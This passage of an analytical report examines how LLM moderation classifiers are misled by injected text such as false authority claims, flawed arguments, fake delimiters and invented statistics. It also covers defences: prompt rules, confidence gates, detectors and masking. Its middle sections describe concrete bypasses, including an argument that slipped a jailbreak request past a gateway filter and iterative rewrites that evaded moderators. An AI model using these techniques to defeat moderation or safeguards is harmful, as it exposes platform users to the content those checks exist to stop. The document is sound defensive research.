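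The two decision models were harder to mislead with these notes, but an attacker who could query them succeeded much more often. A limited search over handwritten phrases found texts that misled Microsoft-Decision-1 on 95% of articles and Jev on 78%. With Jev, 45% of all articles changed label without an alarm.

### What happens to a service that acts above 0.8

Hu and colleagues tested a confidence threshold against a wider range of added texts. Their hypothetical service acts on an answer if Jev's confidence is at least 0.8, a value from one of TypeSafe's own examples, and sends the rest to a person. They used only questions that Jev had answered correctly with at least that confidence before the attack. When they repeated the requests unaltered, 99.4% of the answers stayed above the threshold and none was wrong. Under attack, 41.3% of decisions went to a person, and 23.5% of those the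 service still executed were wrong, so 13.8% of attacked requests (58.7% × 23.5%) ended in a wrong automatic action.

These averages include many edits that hardly ever worked, so the separate methods are more informative.

| Added or altered text | Still above 0.8 | Wrong among these | Wrong automatic actions, of all attacked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command that redefines the task | 42.1% | 98.1% | 41% |
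| False claim of authority | 32.1% | 95.7% | 31% |
| Flawed reasoning | 33.3% | 81.6% | 27% |
| Irrelevant background | 41.5% | 56.3% | 23% |
| Opinion | 37.2% | 41.0% | 15% |
| Synonyms | 78.6% | 0.9% | 1% |

The gate stopped most of the attacks in every row, mainly by passing them to people. But when a flawed argument was present and Jev was still confident, it was wrong about four times out of five. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut the overall share of executed decisions that were wrong to 7.9%, but left only 37.7% of attacked requests automatic. The search that produced these texts stopped once an answer was wrong by a margin of 0.1 and did not optimise for high confidence, so an attacker trying to get past the gate could probably do better. Xu and colleagues likewise found that ordinary background details often produced confident wrong choices.

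The 41.3% refers to attacked requests only. If few authors attack, moderators have little extra work, but reviewing the lowest-confidence posts also has little benefit, because most of the queue is honest but ambiguous posts. Yao and colleagues cite a study of open guardrail models in which reviewing 10% of traffic reduced the share of attacks that got through by only six percentage points, from 60% to 54%.

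Some services apply a threshold without human review. Agentgateway, an open-source program that sits between users and language models, uses Jev to score each request from 0 to 3 for attempts to make a model drop its rules, and rejects anything that scores 2 or more. Hu and colleagues sent it a well-known request of this kind, which scored 2.5, and the gateway rejected it in all three trials. When they inserted an argument that the request concerned only the format of the answer, the score fell to about 1.8 and the request got through all three times. This is a single request, but a filter that looks for commands would have missed the argument because it contained none.

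### Asking again, or asking another model

An operator can get a second answer and send disagreements to a moderator. This catches a mistake only if the second answer doesn't repeat it. If the added text moves both answers in the same direction, the second will nearly always repeat the first's mistake, and the check will catch almost nothing.

That happened with the note claiming certainty. Yao and colleagues paired each of the three language models with each of the others, and the second model chose the same wrong label for 99% to 100% of the first model's tampered answers. Asking the same model a reworded question with the options shuffled also gave the same wrong label every time. On Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash, a gate that raised an alarm for either low confidence or disagreement between the two phrasings missed all 384 tampered answers. On GPT-6 Luna, the two phrasings disagreed on 7%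 of untampered articles, so the check exceeded the 5% limit.

Jev was a better second opinion because the note rarely worked on it. It repeated the wrong label for only 10% to 12% of the language models' tampered answers, and the combined gate missed only about 12% of the tampered answers from Kimi-K3 and from Qwen3.8-Flash. The check was again unusable with GPT-6 Luna, because the two disagreed on 6% of untampered articles, above the 5% limit. Since Jev's accuracy on untampered news was about the same, an operator might simply let Jev make the decision. The study did not test an adaptive attacker who knew about the pair and would look for text that misleads both models.

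Arguments may sway several models at once more easily than commands do. Hu and colleagues took the texts their search had found against Jev and gave them unchanged to eight open decision models. The models then got between 34.0% and 51.7% of the questions they had previously answered correctly wrong. For flawed reasoning alone, the range was 55% to 96%. Hu and colleagues didn't measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer to the same question, but at rates this high, a second opinion can help only a little.

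### Warnings and rules in the prompt

The defences so far inspect the answer, whereas a prompt rule is meant to stop the added text from affecting it. The simplest rule is a sentence after the question that calls the text untrusted and tells the model never to follow instructions in it. A fuller version puts the text between delimiters, markers that show where it begins and ends, and explains them. Yao and colleagues' rules tell the model to treat everything between the markers as material to classify, to consider only the article's own subject, and not to follow or trust any instruction or statement about the correct topic there, whatever authority it claims.

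| System | No instruction | Brief warning | Delimiters and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 99% | 33% (after the question) |
| Kimi-K3 | 100% | 100% | 2% (in the system message) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 100% | 99% | 2% (in the system message) |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 76% | 0% | 0% (after the question) |
| Jev 1.14 | 15% | 9% | 3% (after the question) |

The figures are success rates for the note claiming certainty, on 300 news articles. The brief warning barely reduced that note's success on the language models, though it cut the plain note's success by 13 to 22 percentage points. On Microsoft-Decision-1 the same warning stopped the attack completely, so a test on one system is weak evidence about another. The fuller rules reduced the attack's success at least somewhat on every system, and accuracy on untampered articles changed by at most one point.

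GPT-6 Luna is the outlier in the last column. Its prompt put the rules after the question, whereas two of the other systems received them in the system message, the part of a request reserved for the developer's instructions. When Yao and colleagues moved the rules word for word into GPT-6 Luna's system message, the success rate fell from 33% to 3%. A version that also stated the model's role and task lowered it to 1%. Developers often train models to give system messages priority, which may explain the difference, but the comparison covers only one model.

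Placement mattered even more against an attacker who knew the markers. Such an attacker can type a fake closing marker into the article, so that the note after it appears to come from the operator. On GPT-6 Luna, this succeeded on 89% of articles when the rules came after the question, compared with 29% for the ordinary note on the same articles. When the rules were in the system message, it succeeded on 3% or 4%. On each of the other four systems, it succeeded on at most 2 of 95 articles. An operator could also strip the markers from incoming posts or pick random ones for each request, but the study tested neither. It also did not separate the effect of the markers from that of the rules.

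This is the best result for any defence that leaves the post intact. With a system message and a gate added, at most 1% of articles changed label on the three language models without raising an alarm. The result comes from testing only a few handwritten attacks on news articles, and an attacker who searched for wording that defeats these particular rules might succeed more often.

### Detectors that look for instructions

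A platform can also run a separate model on each post before classification and hold back anything that looks like an injected instruction. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, compared four such detectors on 47,611 texts: Jev, two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, and GPT-5.5 prompted to estimate the probability of an attack. The AUROC ranged from 0.714 to 0.897. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless texts, the detectors caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of the attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) similarly reports that several other detectors ranked attacks well but performed poorly under strict limits on false alarms.

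Better-calibrated probabilities don't close this gap. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides a model's raw score by a constant before turning it into a probability. This changes the scores without reordering them, so the detector catches the same attacks at a given false alarm rate.

Lan and colleagues also sent uncertain cases to GPT-5.5 for review. To miss at most 1% of attacks, each detector had to send more than 91.8% of all inputs to the reviewer, and the whole system still flagged 41% to 46% of harmless texts. Much of this was due to the reviewer's threshold, which was so strict that the reviewer had flagged 98.6% of harmless texts during calibration. The test set consisted mostly of attacks from a single benchmark, so a platform's own figures would differ, but nothing here suggests that a general-purpose detector could block posts automatically.

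Training a model to resist injections can teach it to react to the form of a text instead of its purpose. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested two training methods, StruQ and SecAlign, and five separate detectors, using only harmless text. In one experiment, they put two ordinary exam questions into the same prompt. Llama-3 trained with StruQ refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time, compared with 0.5% and 4% without that training. Attacks in the training data usually come late in the prompt, so the model had apparently learned to refuse requests that appear there.

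The detectors reacted to particular words. On 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks, LakeraGuard flagged 58.5%, compared with 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts. Part of that gap may come from other differences between the two sets, so the cleaner comparison is the one in which the researchers removed the suspicious words from the same prompts:

| Detector | With the words | Without them |
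|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two detectors flagged most harmless text either way. A prompted classifier outputs labels instead of answering or refusing exam questions, so the figures for StruQ do not translate directly into moderation errors, but the detectors' mistakes do. A post that warns about a scam by quoting its instructions would contain exactly the words these detectors look for, while a persuasive argument with no command in it would contain nothing for them to detect.

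### What carries over to misleading statistics

The notes in Yao and colleagues' study contained the answer, and rules against believing such notes defeated them. The council survey in the pool post gives no instruction and names no label, so a classifier could follow every one of those rules and still lower its probability of a violation because it took the 87% as evidence. The advice to judge only what the text is about doesn't help much either, because the survey is part of what the post is about.

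The closest test of statistics comes from a different task. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, had language models summarise the opinions of small groups on political questions and replaced one participant's opinion with an attack. Attacks with fictitious statistics, one of five styles, shifted the summary's position less often than direct orders or claims that the group could never agree. However, every attack also told the model to abandon its task or falsely claimed that the task was already complete, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the statistics.

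In the same work, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 99.3% of the injected texts and none of the genuine opinions, far better than any detector in Lan and colleagues' comparison. All the injected texts came from 40 handwritten templates, which may have made them easy to recognise. Yet deleting the flagged texts reduced the share of shifted summaries only from 57.9% to 47.7% on Llama 3.1 8B. Almost all the attacks were gone by then, so much of the remaining error probably came from the model's difficulty in working out what the majority thought. Adding a structured summary of each opinion and training the model to count positions before writing reduced the share to 20.2%.

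The gap between ranking and detection comes from how confident a model is on ordinary posts, whatever the added text contains, so a confidence gate could also miss labels changed by a false figure. A second model helps only if the figure does not sway it too. It is unknown whether an invented statistic makes a model as confident in a wrong label as an explicit claim of certainty does. Hu and colleagues measured the effect of arguments in most detail but tested no defence against them.

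An operator could write a rule telling the classifier to treat any statistic in a post as an unverified claim and check whether the content policy depends on it. Such a rule lacks the guarantee that masking gives. The closest evidence comes from Wan, Wu and colleagues, who placed a warning before invented evidence. The warning lowered models' belief in false claims, but belief stayed well above its level before the models saw the evidence. A proper test would compare posts with and without an invented figure under three prompts, one with no rule, one with a rule against following instructions in the post and one with a rule about statistics. It would also need honest posts in which the correct decision depends on the number, because a classifier told to discount figures might overlook a dangerous dose.

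## What the defences are worth on a moderation platform

Flip rates and false alarm rates describe single decisions, but a platform makes millions of decisions a day, mostly about harmless posts, and authors notice which posts stay up. Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* that researchers have studied individual moderation decisions at length but have done much less work on how a platform should combine them.

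### Ten million posts a day

Take an invented platform that receives 10 million posts a day, of which 1% break a rule. That makes 100,000 violating posts and 9,900,000 harmless ones. The operator adds a check for crafted context with a false alarm rate of 5% and sends every flagged post to a moderator. The harmless posts alone then produce

9,900,000 × 0.05 = 495,000

reviews a day. At 30 seconds each, the reviews take 4,125 hours, or about 516 eight-hour shifts.

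The benefit to the platform depends on how many authors manipulate context. Suppose that only violating posts contain crafted context, that the check flags 80% of these posts, and that the crafted context would get 30% of them approved without the check. Suppose also that the classifier correctly labels every violating post without crafted context.

| Violating posts with crafted context | All flagged posts | Manipulated posts among them | Wrong approvals prevented | Reviews per wrong approval prevented |
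|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500,750 | 800 (0.2%) | 240 | 2,086 |
| 10% | 507,500 | 8,000 (1.6%) | 2,400 | 211 |
| 50% | 537,500 | 40,000 (7.4%) | 12,000 | 45 |
| 100% | 575,000 | 80,000 (13.9%) | 24,000 | 24 |

The totals include false alarms on untampered violating posts. Even if every violator used crafted context, about six in seven flagged posts would be untampered. There seem to be no published figures for how common crafted context is on real platforms, so an operator can't tell which row applies without auditing its own posts.

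In the 10% row, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08% for half of the flagged posts to actually be manipulated. The injection detectors that Lan and colleagues tested caught at most an eighth of attacks even at a false alarm rate of 1%, more than ten times as high.

An operator can reduce the workload by comparing scores with and without numbers only for posts that contain numbers, since the comparison is meaningless for the rest. If 5% of harmless posts cite a statistic, a 5% false alarm rate on those produces 24,750 reviews a day instead of 495,000. The operator could also review a post only when the classifier would leave it up as written but remove it with its numbers masked, since violators want their posts to stay up.

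Masking on its own sends no posts to review, and its errors are wrong labels, which are harder to notice. If masking caused the classifier to remove one harmless post in a thousand that it would otherwise have left up, the platform would wrongly remove another 9,900 posts a day.

### How authors adapt

If the platform starts masking numbers for its rule on exclusion, authors who relied on survey figures will see their posts disappear and try something else. They don't need to know about the masking, because they can copy posts that stay up. They might write "nearly nine in ten residents", post the survey as a chart, or argue that the post is really about crowding. The experiments with majority claims, printed ratings and flawed arguments suggest that each of these could work. Readers still see the unmasked post, so an author can leave the 87% in for them and add an argument for the classifier.

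When authors adapt to a defence, it prevents fewer wrong approvals but still causes most of its false alarms. In the 10% row, the check prevents 2,400 wrong approvals a day. If three quarters of the manipulating authors learn to get past it, it prevents only 600, and the platform still has 495,000 false alarms on harmless posts.

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how people disguise posts in practice. The researchers collected 5,002 posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms. Each had escaped moderation until users reported it. The posts contained advertising that lures users elsewhere, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, or spam. Five professional moderators worked out what each post meant and how its author had disguised it.

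The researchers first gave the posts unchanged to seven leading language models, each with a written rule for the category. A separate model then rewrote the posts over 12 rounds, using the moderator's decisions and stated reasons to revise its approach. A rewrite counted as a success only if it got past the moderator and a comparison model judged the harmful meaning still recognisable.

| Moderator | Original posts missed | Successful rewrites after 12 rounds |
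|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average of all seven | 38.4% | 80.3% |

Most of the increase came in the early rounds. Between 49% and 55% of rewrites prepared against one of the top three models also worked on another, so an author could practise on a different model from the one the platform uses. Training three smaller models on 5,000 labelled posts from a real platform hardly helped. One improved from 92.2% to 89.1%, and the other two became slightly worse.

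Success depended heavily on the rewriting model. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp succeeded on 73.0% of posts and GPT-5.5 on 12.3%, mainly because GPT-5.5 usually refused, gave warnings or wrote something that complied with the rules. The 80.3% figure therefore applies to an author who has a capable and willing model and access to the moderator's reasons.

The posts also differ from the pool post in that their authors mostly hid the violation itself, with similar-sounding words, split characters or coded expressions, instead of adding evidence around it. This doesn't show that invented statistics are rare, because Jian and colleagues selected posts that looked like deliberate disguises, and a post with a false survey might not have qualified. Some of the later rewrites did imitate official notices, which is a sign of authority. Others used digits that sound like words, so a platform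 that masked every number would have hidden the violation from its own classifier. The benchmark contains no harmless posts, so a moderator that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

Authors can also exploit the difference between what people see and what a model reads. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, scattered short toxic sentences through favourable reviews and used layout and emphasis to make the toxic words stand out to readers. In their most recognisable design, 92% of participants noticed the harmful content. Ten moderation systems flagged 45% to 100% of the original sentences, depending on the system and the kind of harm, but at most 17% of the altered texts. With up to three attempts per text, detection fell below 1% for designs in which at least 86% of people noticed the harmful content.

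Part of this effect comes from the harmless text around the message. Mixing toxic words into a review without visual emphasis got about 70% of texts past Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, and adding emphasis raised this to 99%. Changing the classifiers' thresholds gave little protection and reduced their accuracy on ordinary text. The participants knew they were looking for harmful content, so people scrolling through a feed would probably notice less of it. An operator could give a model a picture of the post as readers see it, but the model would then also see any numbers in the picture.

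### What economic theory says about strategic authors

In *Robust Content Moderation*, Kominers and Shapiro (2024) ask what a platform can achieve when authors and readers both respond to its rules. In their model, a sender sends a signal about some fact, such as how to build a device or whether a vaccine is safe. A moderator can block, flag or alter any signal before a receiver sees it and acts. The moderator may know the truth, but can't control what the sender tries to send or how the receiver reacts.

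A moderation policy is robust if the receiver cannot bring back the outcome that would have occurred without it. The main result is that a policy can be robust only if it removes information. To see why, suppose that some procedure Γ, which requires no knowledge of the truth, can turn the moderated messages back into the originals:

original messages = Γ(moderated messages)

The receiver can then apply Γ and act exactly as before. If no such procedure exists, the moderator has removed information.

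When senders can also adapt, the policy must remove the information in every equivalent form. If a platform deletes only correct instructions, a sender can write the steps in reverse and a reader can put them back in order. Removal can also prevent good outcomes, since the same chemistry may be useful for making fertiliser.

Masking fits this model if the classifier is treated as the receiver and the masking step as the moderator. Masking removes only numbers, so an author can restore much of the lost information by putting it in words. The Provenance Gate removes every form of the information, but only from replies and reports. The theorem applies only by analogy, because a platform can't choose its readers, whereas the operator chooses the classifier and wouldn't need masking if that classifier gave invented figures no weight.

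Kominers and Shapiro also separate moderation of what readers learn from moderation of how people express themselves. A rule against calls for exclusion mostly moderates expression. The platform achieves its aim by taking the post down, whatever readers believe afterwards, so it doesn't have to remove information. But their model assumes that the moderator sees each message correctly, and crafted context works by making a classifier misread the message.

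The theory gives less support to leaving the pool post up with a note that nobody has verified the survey, because a note removes no information and readers who distrust the platform can ignore it. Kominers and Shapiro connect this with the history of third-party fact-checking, which platforms adopted later than rules on privacy or spam and which X and Meta have since ended or cut back. They also cite survey experiments in which people believed flagged statements less, including people with little trust in fact-checkers, so many readers apparently do take notes into account.

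A second model concerns how far authors will go. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, represent an author's sincere message as a point x and the published post as z. The author gains by following a harmful trend e, but only if the post stays up, and pays a cost for departing from x:

payoff = (z · e if the post stays up, otherwise 0) − c‖z − x‖²

Without moderation, the author chooses z = x + e/(2c). In one dimension, with x = 0, e = 1 and c = 0.5, this gives z = 1. If the platform removes everything above 0.6, the author posts at 0.6. A well-placed limit therefore makes many posts milder, but the limit with the most influence may also block many people. Finding the best compromise is NP-hard even for linear filters, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

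In this model, an author who moves to 0.6 has written a milder post, but in practice an author can also lower the measured score by adding an invented survey and leaving the call for exclusion unchanged. The post then appears to comply, but the platform doesn't get the benefit. Language models make the extra text very easy to write.

### Who bears the errors

An average false alarm rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose again that 5% of harmless posts cite a statistic. A check that flags 62% of those posts and 2% of all others has an overall false alarm rate of 5%. Of the 495,000 harmless posts sent to review, about 307,000 would cite a statistic. A nurse who quotes trial results in every post would have to wait for a moderator on about three in five posts.

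Health and science posts are especially likely to be wrongly flagged because they contain features that the defences count against a post, such as precise figures and appeals to expert bodies. A search for outside support may also find nothing on a new or local study. If masking hides a dangerous dose, however, the classifier can miss a harmful post.

People who argue against hate often have to repeat it, so a classifier can mistake their posts for hateful ones. In Brook and Markov's experiment, the classifier made this mistake with the warning about a far-right movement. When a platform wrongly removes such a post, it helps the people the post criticised.

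The target of a malicious report may have written nothing unusual. If the report misleads the classifier, as Lu and colleagues' false reviewer notes did, the target cannot see or answer its argument. Withholding the text of reports from the classifier protects such people, but it also excludes honest explanations.

Human review corrects only some of these errors. Yang and colleagues showed harmless texts to two groups of people, who wrongly reported harmful content in 2.7% and 3.4% of their judgments. If moderators made mistakes at those rates, they would wrongly remove between 13,600 and 16,800 of the 495,000 harmless posts a day. Trained moderators might do better than survey participants, though they have less time and harder cases. In one case that reached Meta's Oversight Board, a Pakistani politician had called in parliament for officials, himself included, to be hanged. Two reviewers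 disagreed about whether a video of the speech broke the rules, and the experts who resolved the disagreement left the video up.

### Explaining a decision to the author

Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires a platform that restricts a post to give its author a clear and specific statement of reasons. According to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the statement must cover any use of automated means in the decision. If the platform relied on its own terms, it must also name the rule and explain why the post is incompatible with it.

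The first decision can be fully automatic, but Article 20 gives the author at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, which can't be made by automated means alone. Article 23 requires platforms, after a warning, to suspend the handling of reports from people who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones.

For the pool post, masking makes the decision easier to explain to the author. The platform can say that the post calls for shutting people out because of their nationality and that no survey result would change this. It can add that an automated system made the decision with the numbers hidden, so the 87% had no influence. If a second model writes the explanation from the original post, it may cite the figure as a reason even though the classifier never received it. The operator should give that model the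 masked copy or use a prepared explanation for each rule.

The explanation is harder to defend when the masked number was important. Someone whose post about a medicine was removed could fairly object that the classifier never received the dose. The platform would then have to reconsider the whole post, and the person handling the complaint would need both the original text and a record of what the classifier received. Article 17 requires reasons as precise as the circumstances reasonably allow, though it doesn't mention masking. It is hard to see how an author could challenge such a decision without knowing that the system had hidden part of the post.

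Explanations also help authors who want to evade the rules, and the rewriting model in *EvoHarmBench* used the moderator's reasons to do this. The risk depends on the defence. Authors who know about masking still can't change the label by choosing a different masked number, though they may use words instead. Publishing the exact wording of a prompt rule would help them tailor posts to get around it. A platform can explain which rule a post broke and what the classifier read without publishing the prompt.

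Meta has four months from 30 November 2026 to make complaints and reports easier to submit on Facebook and Instagram, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) adds that users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks, instead of 11 to 20. This should help people with genuine grievances, but it will also make malicious reporting quicker. If a platform uses a model to sort complaints and reports, the people who write them have another place to put misleading context.

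### Whether partial defences are worth deploying

A partial defence is useful because most authors are not researchers who can test many versions of a post on the classifier. Someone who adds one untested sentence to a post may never try again, and a defence that works only against such people still prevents some wrong approvals. Masking also costs little because it needs no extra reviewers, and its guarantee for the values it removes holds however good the attacker's model becomes.

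Large platforms have a legal reason to act on known tactics too. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises Meta for not sufficiently assessing methods that scam advertisers used repeatedly, such as faking public figures' endorsements of investments. It also says that Meta failed to learn from earlier experience. These findings are preliminary, and Meta can still reply, but a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. An operator might face a similar complaint if it knew that invented evidence changed its classifier's labels and did nothing about it.

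Critics of partial defences can point out that authors adapt quickly. In *EvoHarmBench*, one rewriting strategy often worked for a group of similar posts, so one person's discovery can spread to many others. Authors may also switch from a form that is easy to detect, such as a percentage, to one that is harder to detect, such as an argument. Meanwhile, the defence continues to disadvantage honest authors. Managers may also use a defence as a reason to reduce human review before anyone has shown that the defence works.

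These objections are strong against a general check with a 5% false alarm rate. Unless manipulation is very common, moderators would spend nearly all their time on untampered posts, and the platform could probably use them better elsewhere. The objections are weaker against masking numbers under a rule where no number could change the correct label, or against withholding the text of replies and reports from the classifier. Both create little extra work, and an operator can reverse them easily. But masking has a clear benefit only if invented figures change moderation labels, which nobody has yet measured directly.

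### A fair test on real posts

A fair test would start with a random sample of a platform's posts, including unreported ones, because users miss some violations. Since violations are rare, the researchers would add known evasions and then weight the results to match how often such posts really occur. Several trained moderators would read each full post and label it without seeing the classifier's answer, and the researchers would report how often the moderators disagreed.

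The test should compare each defence with the undefended classifier and with a simpler use of the same resources. If a quality check sends 20,000 posts a day to moderators, the simpler alternative is to send them the 20,000 posts the classifier is least certain about. The check is worth using only if it finds more violations or prevents more wrongful removals than this alternative.

For each defence, the results should include:

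- the number of violating posts left up and harmless posts removed, as separate figures
- reviews per day, and the share of those reviews that change the outcome
- false alarm rates for posts that cite statistics, counter-speech, health and science posts, and posts that attract hostile reports
- the share of removals that the platform reverses after a complaint, and how long the author has to wait

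Confirming a very low false alarm rate takes a large sample. If a check flags none of n harmless posts, the 95% upper limit on its false alarm rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.08% would therefore take at least 3,750 harmless posts with no false alarms, and the same number for each group that researchers want to assess separately.

The attackers in the test should know which defence they face. Some should see only whether a post stays up, as an ordinary author does, while others should also receive the statement of reasons. Both groups should have a fixed number of attempts, and independent reviewers should confirm that the rewritten posts still break the rule. The researchers should repeat the test with new posts from the platform after several weeks of live use, because authors may by then have found methods that the first round did not include.
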